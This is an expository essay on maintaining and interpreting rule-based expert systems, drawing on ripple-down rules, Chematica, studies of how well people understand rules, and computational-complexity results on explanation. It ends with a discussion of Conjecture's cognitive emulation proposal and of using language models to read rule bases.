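Yolanda Gil and Marcelo Tallis measured changes to their system, EXPECT. It kept its problem-solving methods separate from its facts, so one change to a method could require several others. Gil and Tallis wrote scripts that led a maintainer through the remaining edits and made some of them automatically. Two people made each change with the scripts and two without.

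| Change | Minutes without scripts | Minutes with scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 25 and 22 | 19 and 15 |
| Harder | 74 and 53 | 40 and 41 |

On the harder change, the scripts made 7 or 8 of the 9 or 10 edits. Only four people took part, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap. The experiment compared two ways of editing the same kind of system, so it doesn't show whether a layered model is easier to maintain than flat rules. The time taken without scripts suggests that separating methods from facts creates extra work, because somebody has to keep the two consistent.

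Bottaci's comparison of MYCIN with NEOMYCIN addresses the question more directly but includes no timings. Menzies complained that researchers in this field collected too little data for statistical analysis and did not control for differences between projects.

### Models also need maintenance

People who built libraries of problem-solving methods usually assumed that facts change while the method stays almost constant. Menzies doubted this. He counted at least eight definitions of diagnosis in the literature, three of them from the KADS community alone. If the inventor of one definition took over a system based on another, he might modify it extensively. The boiler company may also have to change its *select* step if it starts to see boilers with two independent faults, because that step throws away evidence of the second fault when the first would explain it.

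One alternative is a single, very general method. Soar works roughly like this, because everything it does is a choice among operators, and people may later describe a series of those choices as diagnosis. Menzies preferred this kind of approach, partly because there is less machinery to maintain. But he criticised Soar for having nowhere to record groups of operators that had proved useful before. A library of methods records such groups well.

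Adding knowledge about how to maintain a system causes a similar difficulty. If a second knowledge base contains advice on repairing the first, somebody may need a third to maintain the second. Menzies called this the recursive maintenance problem. For example, a mistake in one of Gil and Tallis's scripts could introduce errors into every knowledge base it modifies. The problem is manageable if each layer is much smaller or less open to dispute than the one below, but Menzies found almost no projects that had shown this.

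He also questioned whether people spot mistakes in a model just because it is short and written at a high level. His example is an equation for the growth of a population of size N:

dN/dT = rN(1 − N/C)

Here T is time, r is the growth rate, which is negative in a hostile environment, and C is the largest population that the environment can support. The equation gives the wrong result when r is negative and N is greater than C, although it looks reasonable because growth slows to zero as N approaches C. For example, if r is −0.1, C is 100 and N is 200, the right-hand side is −0.1 × 200 × (1 − 2) = 20, so an overcrowded population in a hostile environment grows. Menzies had found that many people did not see the error. He also cites an experiment by Glenford Myers in which 59 experienced professionals looked for errors in a 63-line program and found, on average, five out of 15.

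Running a model is not enough either, unless the observer already knows what it should do. Developers are poor judges of this because they tend to admire their own work. A better method is to collect known inputs and outputs and check whether the model can account for them. Menzies describes a program, QMOD, that tested published theories about how nerves and glands interact in this way. It found unnoticed errors using data that the theorists themselves had published in support. Referees had presumably read those theories with care, so this is fairly strong evidence that reading a model can give people too much confidence in it.

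Menzies was developing a rival approach and worked with the inventor of ripple-down rules, a way of attaching corrections to the rule that went wrong, so he was not a neutral reviewer. Still, his examples do not depend on which approach is better.

### When the model and the code part company

Many KADS models were documents. Programmers read them and then wrote the system in another language, which left two descriptions of the same program to maintain. Suppose the boiler company raises its pressure limit, and the maintainer changes the code but puts off updating the model. If the model is never updated, the next maintainer may trust it over the code because it is easier to read, and plan a change using the old limit.

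Newell had required a level's definition in its own terms to agree with its definition in terms of the level below. Engineers have strong reasons to keep a circuit consistent with its logic diagram, because the machine fails otherwise. But a program keeps working when its model is out of date, and the mismatch causes problems later, when someone relies on the model.

The most direct remedy is to generate the program from the model, or to run the model itself, so that people have only one thing to edit. XPLAIN generated its advice program this way, and Digital's RIME tools turned a maintainer's answers into rules. SALT generated about 70% of the rules, by Menzies's count. The other 932 were not generated, so nothing would automatically keep them consistent with the rest. People can also edit the generated rules directly in an emergency. Their change then disappears the next time somebody runs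 the generator, or nobody dares to run it again.

Generating rules also means relying partly on the generator being right. TINA, a prototype by Richard Benjamins, assembled diagnostic methods from a hierarchy of options to suit the available data and knowledge. The hierarchy was fixed, and there was no guidance on how to revise it after experience with the results. For a company with one boiler program, maintaining a generator could easily be more work than maintaining four rules.

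### Ontologies and decision models

*The Knowledge Level*, a later review that shares its main title with Newell's paper, judges that he did information-systems researchers a lasting service. The parts of the approach in wide use today are narrower than the layered models of the 1990s. Ontologies are the closest descendant of the domain layer. They define the kinds of thing in a subject and the relations between them, often in a standard language such as OWL. They are attractive partly because they can be reused. In the 1986 proceedings that Baumann edited, Glenn Abrett and Mark Burstein complained that developers usually began each expert system with an empty knowledge base, even though every system needed some of the same general knowledge. Protégé, a Stanford project that began by building knowledge-entry tools for particular problem-solving methods, is now best known as an ontology editor.

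An ontology can record that a leak is a kind of fault and that faults have signs. It does not usually specify the order in which to investigate faults, so a program that uses it needs its own diagnostic method, which may again be hidden in code. Large ontologies can also become hard to navigate, as outsiders found with Cyc's contexts.

Decision models keep more of the reasoning. In Decision Model and Notation, a standard from the Object Management Group, a diagram shows which data and other decisions each decision depends on. The boiler program could have one table that turns readings into findings and another that turns findings into causes. Each table also shows its hit policy, which determines what happens when several rows match. For instance, the policy may forbid overlaps or take the first matching row. This puts conflict resolution beside the rules it affects. Software can also run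 the same tables that the heating engineers read, which removes one common source of drift.

The notation has no library of methods like those in KADS. An author who wants the program to ignore a finding that another finding explains must design the tables to do so, and a later reader may have to infer that intention from the rows.

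## Rule bases built so that rules rarely interact

Layered models such as those in KADS require someone to work out a general method of reasoning before anyone writes a rule. Compton and Jansen doubted that experts could supply one. They examined the problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that added comments on thyroid tests to laboratory reports, and concluded that experts justify their decisions and never report how they reached them. A justification is adequate in its context but causes trouble when a knowledge engineer applies it to other cases.

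GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it grew to about 650 rules for sixty diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. It was only about a tenth of XCON's size, and thyroid medicine presumably changed much more slowly than Digital's catalogue. Menzies cites Compton's report of an expert system, apparently this one, that always needed one more essential change. Menzies takes this as evidence that a knowledge base may never settle, even when its subject is stable.

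Compton and Jansen proposed an alternative method called ripple-down rules. The rebuilt system needed about 550 simpler rules, and people could add ten an hour, up from about two a day. Both versions covered the same subject with a similar number of rules, so the improvement probably came mostly from how the rules were organised. The comparison slightly favours the new method, though, because someone rebuilding a working system already knows what it should conclude.

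### Adding a rule where the mistake occurred

Suppose the parcel shop starts again with a single default rule, which sends everything by road. A clerk checks each result and writes a new rule only when a parcel gets the wrong carrier. After three mistakes the rules are:

| Rule | When the engine tries it | Content | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | Send by road. | None |
| 1 | After Rule 0 | If urgent, send by air. | Urgent documents |
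| 2 | If Rule 1 matches | If it contains a lithium battery, send by road. | Urgent laptop |
| 3 | If Rule 1 matches and Rule 2 does not | If it contains a power bank, send by road. | Urgent power bank |

The answer comes from the last rule that matches. When the urgent power bank arrived, only Rules 0 to 2 existed, and the stock list did not describe the power bank as containing a battery. Rule 1 matched and Rule 2 did not, so the program answered air, which the clerk rejected. Because the wrong answer came from Rule 1, the program then showed the new parcel beside the case stored with that rule, the urgent documents. The clerk had to choose at least one difference between the two parcels as the condition of a new rule, which the program attached at the point where the search had ended.

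The new rule cannot affect most parcels. If a parcel isn't urgent, the engine never reaches Rule 3. An urgent laptop stops at Rule 2. Rule 3 can redirect only parcels that Rule 1 used to send by air, and the clerk's condition keeps it from redirecting the stored documents. In the shop's original list, the same correction failed because a rule higher up sent the power bank by air first.

Gaines and Compton state the general result that a new ripple-down rule can change the conclusion only for cases that one existing rule used to decide. Ripple-down rules can express exactly what ordinary rules can, but the links between them limit how much a person has to consider before making a change.

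The links limit the damage from a bad rule but don't prevent it. The clerk could have chosen weight as the difference and written "if it weighs more than 200 grams, send by road". The program would accept this because the power bank is heavier than the documents. An urgent book that was correctly sent by air before would then go by road, and nobody would know until the customer complained. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that checking against stored cases does not fully validate a rule.

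In a later version, one case can have several conclusions. The engine tries every top-level rule, so a new one might match any case, and preventing wrong matches depends more on checking the stored cases than on the links between rules. The program shows the expert a stored case that the proposed rule wrongly matches, and the expert adds a condition to exclude it. They repeat this until the rule wrongly matches no stored cases. Richards and Menzies report that experts usually reach a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

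### Rules written by pathologists

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney for about four years in the early 1990s. It had about 200 rules when it went into service and about 2,000 at the end. Richards and Menzies put the total development time at about 100 hours, or three minutes per rule. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that a trainee pathologist wrote the rules, and that PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports a day, with a pathologist checking the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when a new information system could not exchange cases with it.

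Pacific Knowledge Systems, founded by people who had worked on PEIRS, sells a successor to it. According to the same appendix, pathologists have built more than 800 knowledge bases with the successor after a few days' training, and the largest has about 16,000 rules. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Writing its rules took about 28 hours in the first year and at most ten in each later year, for a total of at most 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), a study of the company's logs by Compton and others, found that experts could add rules very quickly regardless of the size or age of the knowledge base.

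This is the best evidence in the literature that size alone does not make a rule base hard to change. XCON's maintainers needed about a year to learn 1,000 rules, whereas a pathologist can correct a base of 16,000 rules without having read it. The figures come from people with an interest in the method, and according to the appendix, Compton owns a few shares in the company. But customers would probably not have kept adding rules for years if they had found them unmanageable.

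There is less evidence on accuracy. Across the company's customers, more than 80% of patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them, and the appendix gives no rate of wrong comments. The company's systems produce over 28 million reports a year, so if 80% went out unchecked and one comment in a thousand were wrong, there would be more than 20,000 errors a year. The method also relies on somebody noticing errors, since each new rule is written in response to one.

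Compton and colleagues tried to make the program warn users when it might be wrong. It recorded the values that had occurred in earlier cases for each path through the rules, and gave a warning when a new case fell outside them. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the program gave a warning for every error, but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

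### The missing general statement

Suppose the parcel shop begins to send parcels for islands by air even when they aren't urgent. The clerk adds Rule 4, which the engine tries when Rule 1 does not match. The next laptop for an island goes by air, because Rule 2 applies only to urgent parcels. The clerk adds a battery exception under Rule 4, and later a power bank exception. Four rules now keep batteries off aircraft, and none of them records that batteries are dangerous on aircraft. In the original list, a single rule marked such parcels as hazardous, and every carrier rule used it.

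Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, argues that repetition is seldom a major problem in practice because corrections rarely go more than two or three rules deep. Commercial versions can also add the same exception automatically wherever it is needed. But the rule base still lacks the general statement, which Compton and colleagues deliberately gave up. They accept that broad categories let an expert's knowledge apply more widely, but think the difficulty of maintaining those categories outweighs the benefit.

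A change of policy is harder to handle than a mistake. If the airline starts to accept power banks, the next urgent power bank should go by air, yet it may be identical to the stored parcel that the clerk once sent by road, which leaves no difference on which to base a new rule. Gaines and Compton suggest gathering more data or adding an attribute when two identical cases need different answers, but here the old answer is out of date. The purer forms of the method never delete or edit a rule, so the maintainer would have to depart from the method or invent an attribute such as the date.

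Richards and Menzies try to recover the overall view by listing each rule's conditions in a table, grouping the rules that share conditions, and drawing the groups as a hierarchy. For the shop, this would show that Rules 1 to 3 all concern urgent parcels. It would not show that laptops and power banks are both hazardous, because the clerk never entered that idea.

Another variant, nested ripple-down rules, lets an expert define a concept such as "hazardous" in its own set of rules and use it in others. Its developers, Beydoun and Hoffmann, found that changing one concept made it hard to keep the rest of the knowledge base consistent, and Richards concludes that the added structure made maintenance harder. This is probably unavoidable, because when many rules depend on one definition, a single edit to it can correct or break them all.

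The method also suits classification better than tasks such as configuration. A ripple-down system that classifies cases goes through its rules once and does not put its conclusions back into working memory for other rules to use. XCON could not work this way, because each component it placed changed the options for the next. Compton and colleagues sketched a version for such tasks that would store partly finished cases, and Richards reports later research on configuration and planning. The large pathology systems interpret finished sets of results, so their success does not show that XCON's maintainers could have avoided difficulties by organising the rules differently.

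### Tens of thousands of chemical reactions

Chematica, a program from Bartosz Grzybowski's group, has far more rules than XCON, but they seldom interfere with one another. It plans how to make a molecule by working backward from it. Each rule describes a type of reaction and proposes simpler molecules that could produce the target. The program repeats this on those molecules until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy.

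Molga, Gajewska and colleagues (2019) report in *The logic of translating chemical knowledge into machine-processable forms* that chemists wrote more than 75,000 of these rules by hand in just over a decade. Grzybowski told *Chemistry World* that E. J. Corey's program from the 1970s had 300. SYNTHIA, the commercial version of Chematica, now has more than 100,000, according to its help pages.

When several rules match a molecule, Chematica keeps all their proposals, about 100 per molecule on average, and searches among them. A new rule therefore adds options without removing a fact that another rule needs, which was the problem with the cabinet slots.

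Each rule also includes its own context. One rule for adding a small carbon fragment to a ring has 18 fields, which list 14 groups of atoms that a chemist must protect during the reaction and more than 100 that rule it out. The coders write separate, narrower rules for exceptions. A chemist generally cannot reduce one methyl ester in a molecule and leave another intact, so the ordinary rule excludes molecules with more than one. In a few known molecules the shape makes this possible, and each of them has its own rule.

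The rules are still not fully independent. Rules for reactions that remove a group, such as a halogen atom, cause problems when run backward, because the program can propose adding a halogen almost anywhere. Strieth-Kalthoff, Szymkuć and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthetic Planning Needs Both Data and Expert Knowledge* that such proposals can overwhelm the search for a complex target, so experts restrict these rules. A bad rule doesn't make the other rules wrong, but it can keep the program from reaching them in time.

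Errors also accumulate along a route, as they do in Cyc's long arguments. Molga and colleagues calculate that if 80% of rules are correct, a ten-step route has about a 10% chance of being free of errors.

### Who checks a reaction rule

Most of the responsibility falls on the chemist who writes the rule. Molga and colleagues describe how the chemist studies the reaction's mechanism and published examples, then goes through some 430 groups to decide which are incompatible with the reaction. Szymkuć, a member of the team, coded about 15,000 of the first 60,000 rules herself. A second chemist spending ten minutes on each of 75,000 rules would need about six years of full-time work.

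Automatic checks catch some errors. The program can run a rule forward to check whether the same reaction might also occur elsewhere in the molecule and give more than one product. Side reactions of other types are much harder to detect, according to Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, and whether the program avoids them depends largely on the coder's list of incompatible groups. The program also uses a separate list of several hundred unstable structures to reject impossible molecules, whichever rule produced them.

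Early versions had buttons for approving a suggestion or sending a comment, but few chemists used them and the developers removed them, "perhaps prematurely" in their own view. Laboratory work is a stronger test of the rules. Chemistry World reports that Chematica planned routes to eight difficult targets and improved the yield for some of them. But if each route had ten steps, the eight routes would have used at most 80 of the more than 50,000 rules Chematica had at the time.

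### Safe changes without an overall view

A single rule is easier to understand in Chematica than in a ripple-down rule base. A chemist who knows the notation can judge one of Chematica's rules without looking at any other. In the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1, which uses ripple-down rules, one rule has the single condition that the patient is sick, and concludes diagnosis 15. A physician would think this rule absurd on its own. It makes sense only after its parent rules have established that two measures of thyroid hormone are low and that the hormone that stimulates the thyroid is high. A ripple-down program therefore has to display the whole path of rules, not just the last one.

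Both designs produce traces that a specialist can follow. The thyroid trace is a short list of conditions, and a chemical route is a series of reactions, each with published examples. Chematica's preference for one route over the thousands it rejected is harder to explain. For complex targets, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues found that the number and quality of the rules mattered less than about 1,000 two-step combinations picked by experts. The program needed these combinations to plan several steps ahead, and no single reaction rule contains that strategy.

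Ripple-down rules and Chematica differ most in what a reader can predict. With ripple-down rules that allow one conclusion, a patient reader can start at Rule 0 and work out the answer to any case by hand, without having to remember an engine policy. With Chematica, a reader can predict whether a reaction applies to a molecule but not which route the program will choose, because a ten-step plan involves about 10²⁰ possibilities.

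Changing the rules is fairly safe in both, and a person can make a good correction while knowing very little of the rest. Questions about the whole system are harder to answer. If the parcel shop's insurer asks whether any hazardous parcel can go by air, the clerk who wrote every rule cannot answer from memory. Someone has to trace each path that ends in "send by air" and decide which parcels on it are hazardous, using knowledge that the rule base does not contain.

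## How well people understand rules, and whether symbolic form is enough

The clerk cannot answer the insurer even though each of the shop's rules is a single plain sentence. Researchers have measured how well people understand small sets of rules, and their results help separate the difficulties caused by how rules are written from those caused by how many there are.

Some of the earliest experiments compared ways of writing conditions. In the 1970s, Sime, Green and colleagues found that nested conditionals ("if the parcel is urgent, then..., otherwise...") make it easy to see what happens next. Rules are better suited to working backward from an action to its conditions, such as finding which parcels go by air, because each rule lists the circumstances for its action. Gilmore and Green studied miniature programs in 1984 and proposed that people do best when the notation matches the question.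 The idea held less well for programs drawn as diagrams. In 1993, Moher and colleagues found that people reading a diagram designed to show sequence were much faster at working backward than forward.

People were slightly faster with nested conditionals when the "otherwise" branch restated the condition, beginning "if the parcel is not urgent". Preece and Shinghal wanted the same kind of repetition in Bell Canada's DMS1, where the meaning of the three-lamp rule depended on its position.

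*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) later compared three layouts: tables, trees and rules. Inexperienced users were more accurate with tables on a credit-scoring problem and preferred them, according to the review of earlier work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). But in a 1992 study of games, people preferred trees to tables, so the best layout probably depends on the task. The review also covers an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which people described a program's decisions faster and more accurately from rules whose order did not matter than from an ordered list.

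### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues then ran their own experiments to find which features of a rule set make it slow to use. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. The rules described which foods or medicines suited an alien, so nobody could answer from what they already knew. For example, a line might recommend dairy or vegetables if it was raining and the alien was grumpy.

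Each participant predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change that answer. The rule sets had between two and ten lines. Some defined new concepts, as the parcel shop defined "hazardous", and used them in later lines. Others repeated the full definition wherever the concept was needed.

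| Difference | Extra seconds, foods | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Judging the effect of a changed fact instead of predicting (length experiment) | 13.7 | 21.0 |

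Concepts had a clear effect for both foods and medicines. Extra lines had a statistically significant effect for only one of the two after the researchers corrected for running many tests, and repetition had no significant effect for either. None of these features made a significant difference to accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate when they had to judge the effect of a changed fact.

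The accuracy figures probably overstate how well people understand the rules. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 recruits. Many of those excluded were presumably rushing to collect their payment, but some may have been unable to follow the rules.

A single definition like the shop's "hazardous" is easier to maintain than repeated exceptions, but Lage and colleagues' results suggest that repetition is easier for someone reading the rules for the first time. However, each named concept in their experiment occurred only twice after its definition, and participants had to use every one. XCON's maintainers, by contrast, saw the word "backplane" in a great many rules and had time to learn it. The review also mentions work by Schmid and colleagues, who found that concepts people recognise can sometimes make a program quicker to follow.

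The table's figures are a poor guide to large systems, because they describe untrained readers answering from a list that fits on one screen, and the participants never had to repair or extend the rules. Maintainers learn which rules belong to which subtask, so they would not read the whole rule base at every step. At one second a line, going through the 772 rules of the first R1 would take about 13 minutes, and doing so for each of the 1,056 steps in an average order would take about 226 hours. In large systems, too, intermediate concepts probably add more difficulty than length does, and the effect of a change is probably especially hard to judge. Both difficulties become more common as a rule base grows, since rules in a system like XCON work largely by producing facts for other rules.

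Size is also an unreliable measure of how easy a small model is to understand. Most programs that learn trees or rules from data use it for this purpose, for example by counting the leaves of a tree. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* reports that studies with users show this is too simple and can even produce models that people cannot understand. Lage and colleagues cite work in which readers sometimes found larger models easier. Mentioning bones and teeth would make the tetracycline rule longer but easier for a physician to understand.

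### What each side means by legible

Defenders of symbolic systems argue that people can inspect every step, follow a run exactly and edit what is wrong. Lenat defended Cyc in this way. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, makes a related argument about models learned from data. She argues that people should use models they can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, because a separate explanation of an opaque model may not match what the model does. Taylor and colleagues accepted that risk when they explained TacAir-Soar's behaviour with a separate program.

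In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently understandable. A long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He and Rudin disagree less than this suggests, because the models she recommends are usually small.

Some AI safety researchers also argue that understanding every part of a system does not amount to understanding the whole. For example, an engineer can understand transistors, how they form a processor, how a compiler works, and the code that trains a neural network, and still not know what the trained network is doing. One reply is that people do understand processors with billions of transistors, because designers gave each level a description that holds without reference to the level below. The cabinet program had no such description, and it bought an unnecessary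 cabinet even though each of its four rules was clear.

The four tests show that much of this dispute is about different things:

- Reading one rule: symbolic systems have a real advantage. A physician can object to a rule about hospital infections but has nothing to say about a single weight in a network.
- Tracing one run: a computer can record every step of either kind of system. The steps of a rule base mean something to a specialist, although a thousand of them in a row may be more than anyone wants to read.
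- Predicting a new case: this is mostly what Lipton's side has in mind, and here the form of the program helps much less than its size and organisation.
- Changing the system safely: a person can edit a rule directly, which is hard to do with a network's weights, but finding out what else the edit affects is a separate problem.

A maintainer of XCON could look up why it chose a backplane but couldn't tell what a new rule would do. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether XCON was legible, depending on whether they mean that its decisions could be traced or that the effects of changing it could be predicted.

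A fair test of Lipton's claim would also need a network and a rule base that do the same job equally well. Comparing a huge rule base with a tiny network that does much less shows little about either form.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tried to compare types of model without relying on readers at all. They count one type as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer certain questions about its decisions. Their models take a list of yes-or-no facts and return yes or no. Suppose such a model decides whether a parcel may go by air and has just refused one. The questions would be:

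- Smallest change: how few facts about the parcel would have to be different for the model to accept it?
- Smallest reason: what is the smallest set of its facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are?
- Checking a reason: does a given set of facts, such as "contains a battery", guarantee a refusal?
- Counting: if some facts are fixed, how many of the possible parcels would the model accept?

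| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method stays within that limit in the worst cases, and most computer scientists think none exists. They also believe the Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than the NP-complete ones.

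A computer can easily check a reason in a decision tree because each parcel follows exactly one branch. The computer follows every branch consistent with "contains a battery", and if they all end in refusal, the battery is reason enough to refuse the parcel. A linear model adds up a weight for each fact and compares the total with a threshold, so the computer can find the smallest change that would reverse the decision by flipping the most influential facts first.

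On these measures, trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, as people generally assume, but neither of the two is easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under standard assumptions, some networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than similar ones with 36. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to how much a case could change without changing the answer, and again finds trees and linear models easier to explain than networks.

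*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows, however, that some explanations are harder to compute for ordered rule lists and unordered rule sets than for decision trees. When a tree makes a decision, a computer can quickly find a reason that would no longer explain the decision if any fact were removed. There is probably no fast way to do this for rules, even if every rule has only a few conditions.

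The trouble arises because several rules can match the same parcel, and an earlier rule may prevent a later one from acting. The insurer's question, whether any hazardous parcel can go by air, is an example of what Ordyniak and colleagues call a global explanation, because it is about all parcels rather than one decision. The computer can answer it with a tree by checking each branch that ends in air. For a list, it has to establish that an earlier rule catches each hazardous parcel before a rule for air can act, and that earlier rule may differ from parcel to parcel.

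Ordyniak and colleagues show that the explosive growth in computation depends only on the number of rules, so the problem stays manageable for a short list of rules even when there are many facts. This result fits Rudin's preference for small models.

These results don't show that rules are as hard to explain as networks, but they do put long rule lists further behind trees in ease of explanation than their appearance suggests. Networks are in general at least as hard to explain as rule lists. A rule list is one way to write a formula built from "and", "or" and "not", and Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly turn any such formula into an equivalent network.

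These results are worst cases, and a real rule base may be far easier, as Preece's group found when it traced the short chains in finished systems. An answer that is quick to compute may also be hard for a person to understand. A linear model with 10,000 weights may quickly yield a smallest reason containing 4,000 facts. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability depend on human readers and that their ranking depends on which questions they picked, and they don't claim to have the right definition.

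### What cognitive emulation would require

The dispute has practical consequences for AI safety. In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued for building AI out of parts that people understand well enough to set limits on what the whole can do. *Cognitive Emulation* describes systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepts that useful systems will contain some, but wants developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is.

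XCON's maintenance problems are not direct evidence against cognitive emulation, because Conjecture does not propose hand-written rules. It says a piece of reasoning can run on either a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it behaves as described and does not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. It compares this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers must mark any code that gives up the usual guarantees about memory.

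They do bear on the condition about leaks. A flat rule base has explicit parts and no hidden computation, yet it leaks constantly, as Rule 4 in the cabinet program showed. Even if developers of a cognitive emulation knew every component and marked all the Magic, they would still have to control how the components affect one another. AT&T's product descriptions and Chematica's reaction rules suggest that such control is possible when the parts can only add limits or options, which severely restricts what they can do.

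Emulating human reasoning is also difficult because somebody has to know the steps, as the history of expert systems shows. The physicians Clancey studied often could not justify rules they followed every day, and Compton and Jansen concluded that experts never report how they reach a decision. Conjecture counts much of human intuition as Magic. At such points, developers would have to either use a component they don't understand or write down a justification that may not be how the expert decides. Knowledge engineers did roughly the latter.

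Conjecture describes its approach as a slower path to general AI. It acknowledges that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, was stronger and in a sense simpler than Deep Blue, which required a great deal of specialised human work. Conjecture also withheld most technical details because it thought other companies were racing to build powerful systems, so it is hard to judge from the 2023 proposal how the parts would fit together.

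Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, treat AI as a software engineering problem. They use the term "software senescence" for the point at which the growing complexity that Lehman described prevents anyone from adding to a program or repairing it. Their example is an anonymous account of the Oracle database, in which millions of lines of code depend on thousands of interacting flags, and each change requires millions of tests that take days to run. They think neural networks are worse because developers can make a network more capable without understanding it any better, which removes the natural limit on growth.

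Leahy and Alfour also argue that readable code makes people accountable. If a social network's recommendation program contained a line that demoted posts by an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. This argument holds for a line that states the harm, but readable code helps less when the harm comes from several reasonable rules together, or from a rule that was lawful when somebody wrote it, as with the 964 Australians who lost their payments.

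In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture promises systems that show in readable language how they work and let users edit how the AI solves a problem. MYCIN's physicians had much the same thing for single rules. To show that its systems go further, Conjecture would need to test whether people who have read a workflow can predict its results on new cases and edit one step without disrupting the others. It would also need to repeat the test after a few years of changes to the workflow.

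### Using a language model to read the rules

Perhaps nobody needs to understand a whole rule base if a program can read it for them. A large language model can go through thousands of rules in minutes, and a maintainer could ask it which rules a proposed change might affect, or ask the insurer's question. But the maintainer would then have to trust the model, which is itself a network that people do not understand. GPT-3's translation into CycL was plausible but wrong, which illustrates the risk, although that model is now very old.

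The form of the rules makes some answers easy to check. If a language model identifies that the new cabinet rule can lead to a second cabinet, it can supply an order that does so, and the maintainer can run that order. An answer that nothing else is affected is much harder to check, because one successful run proves very little. Suppose a change affects ten other rules and the model detects each of them 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will find all ten only about 60% of the time, and the maintainer will not know when it has missed one.

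Ordyniak and colleagues' results also apply to language models. Most computer scientists think that no program, including a language model, can always answer the insurer correctly and quickly for any list of rules. A model may still do very well on ordinary rule bases, where a checker like COVER did well enough. Where possible, the maintainer should ask the model for a proof that a simple program can verify, so that nobody has to trust the model's reading.

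Maintainers can also measure how far to trust a model by planting faults, as Preece and his colleagues did with the satellite program, and counting how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises. The result would hold only for faults like the planted ones, and they would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the model. Leahy and Alfour worry about people using AI to write code, and think coding assistants are already making software much more complex. If a team lets a model write its rules as well as explain them, the rules may still be in plain English, but perhaps nobody on the team will ever have had a reason to read them.
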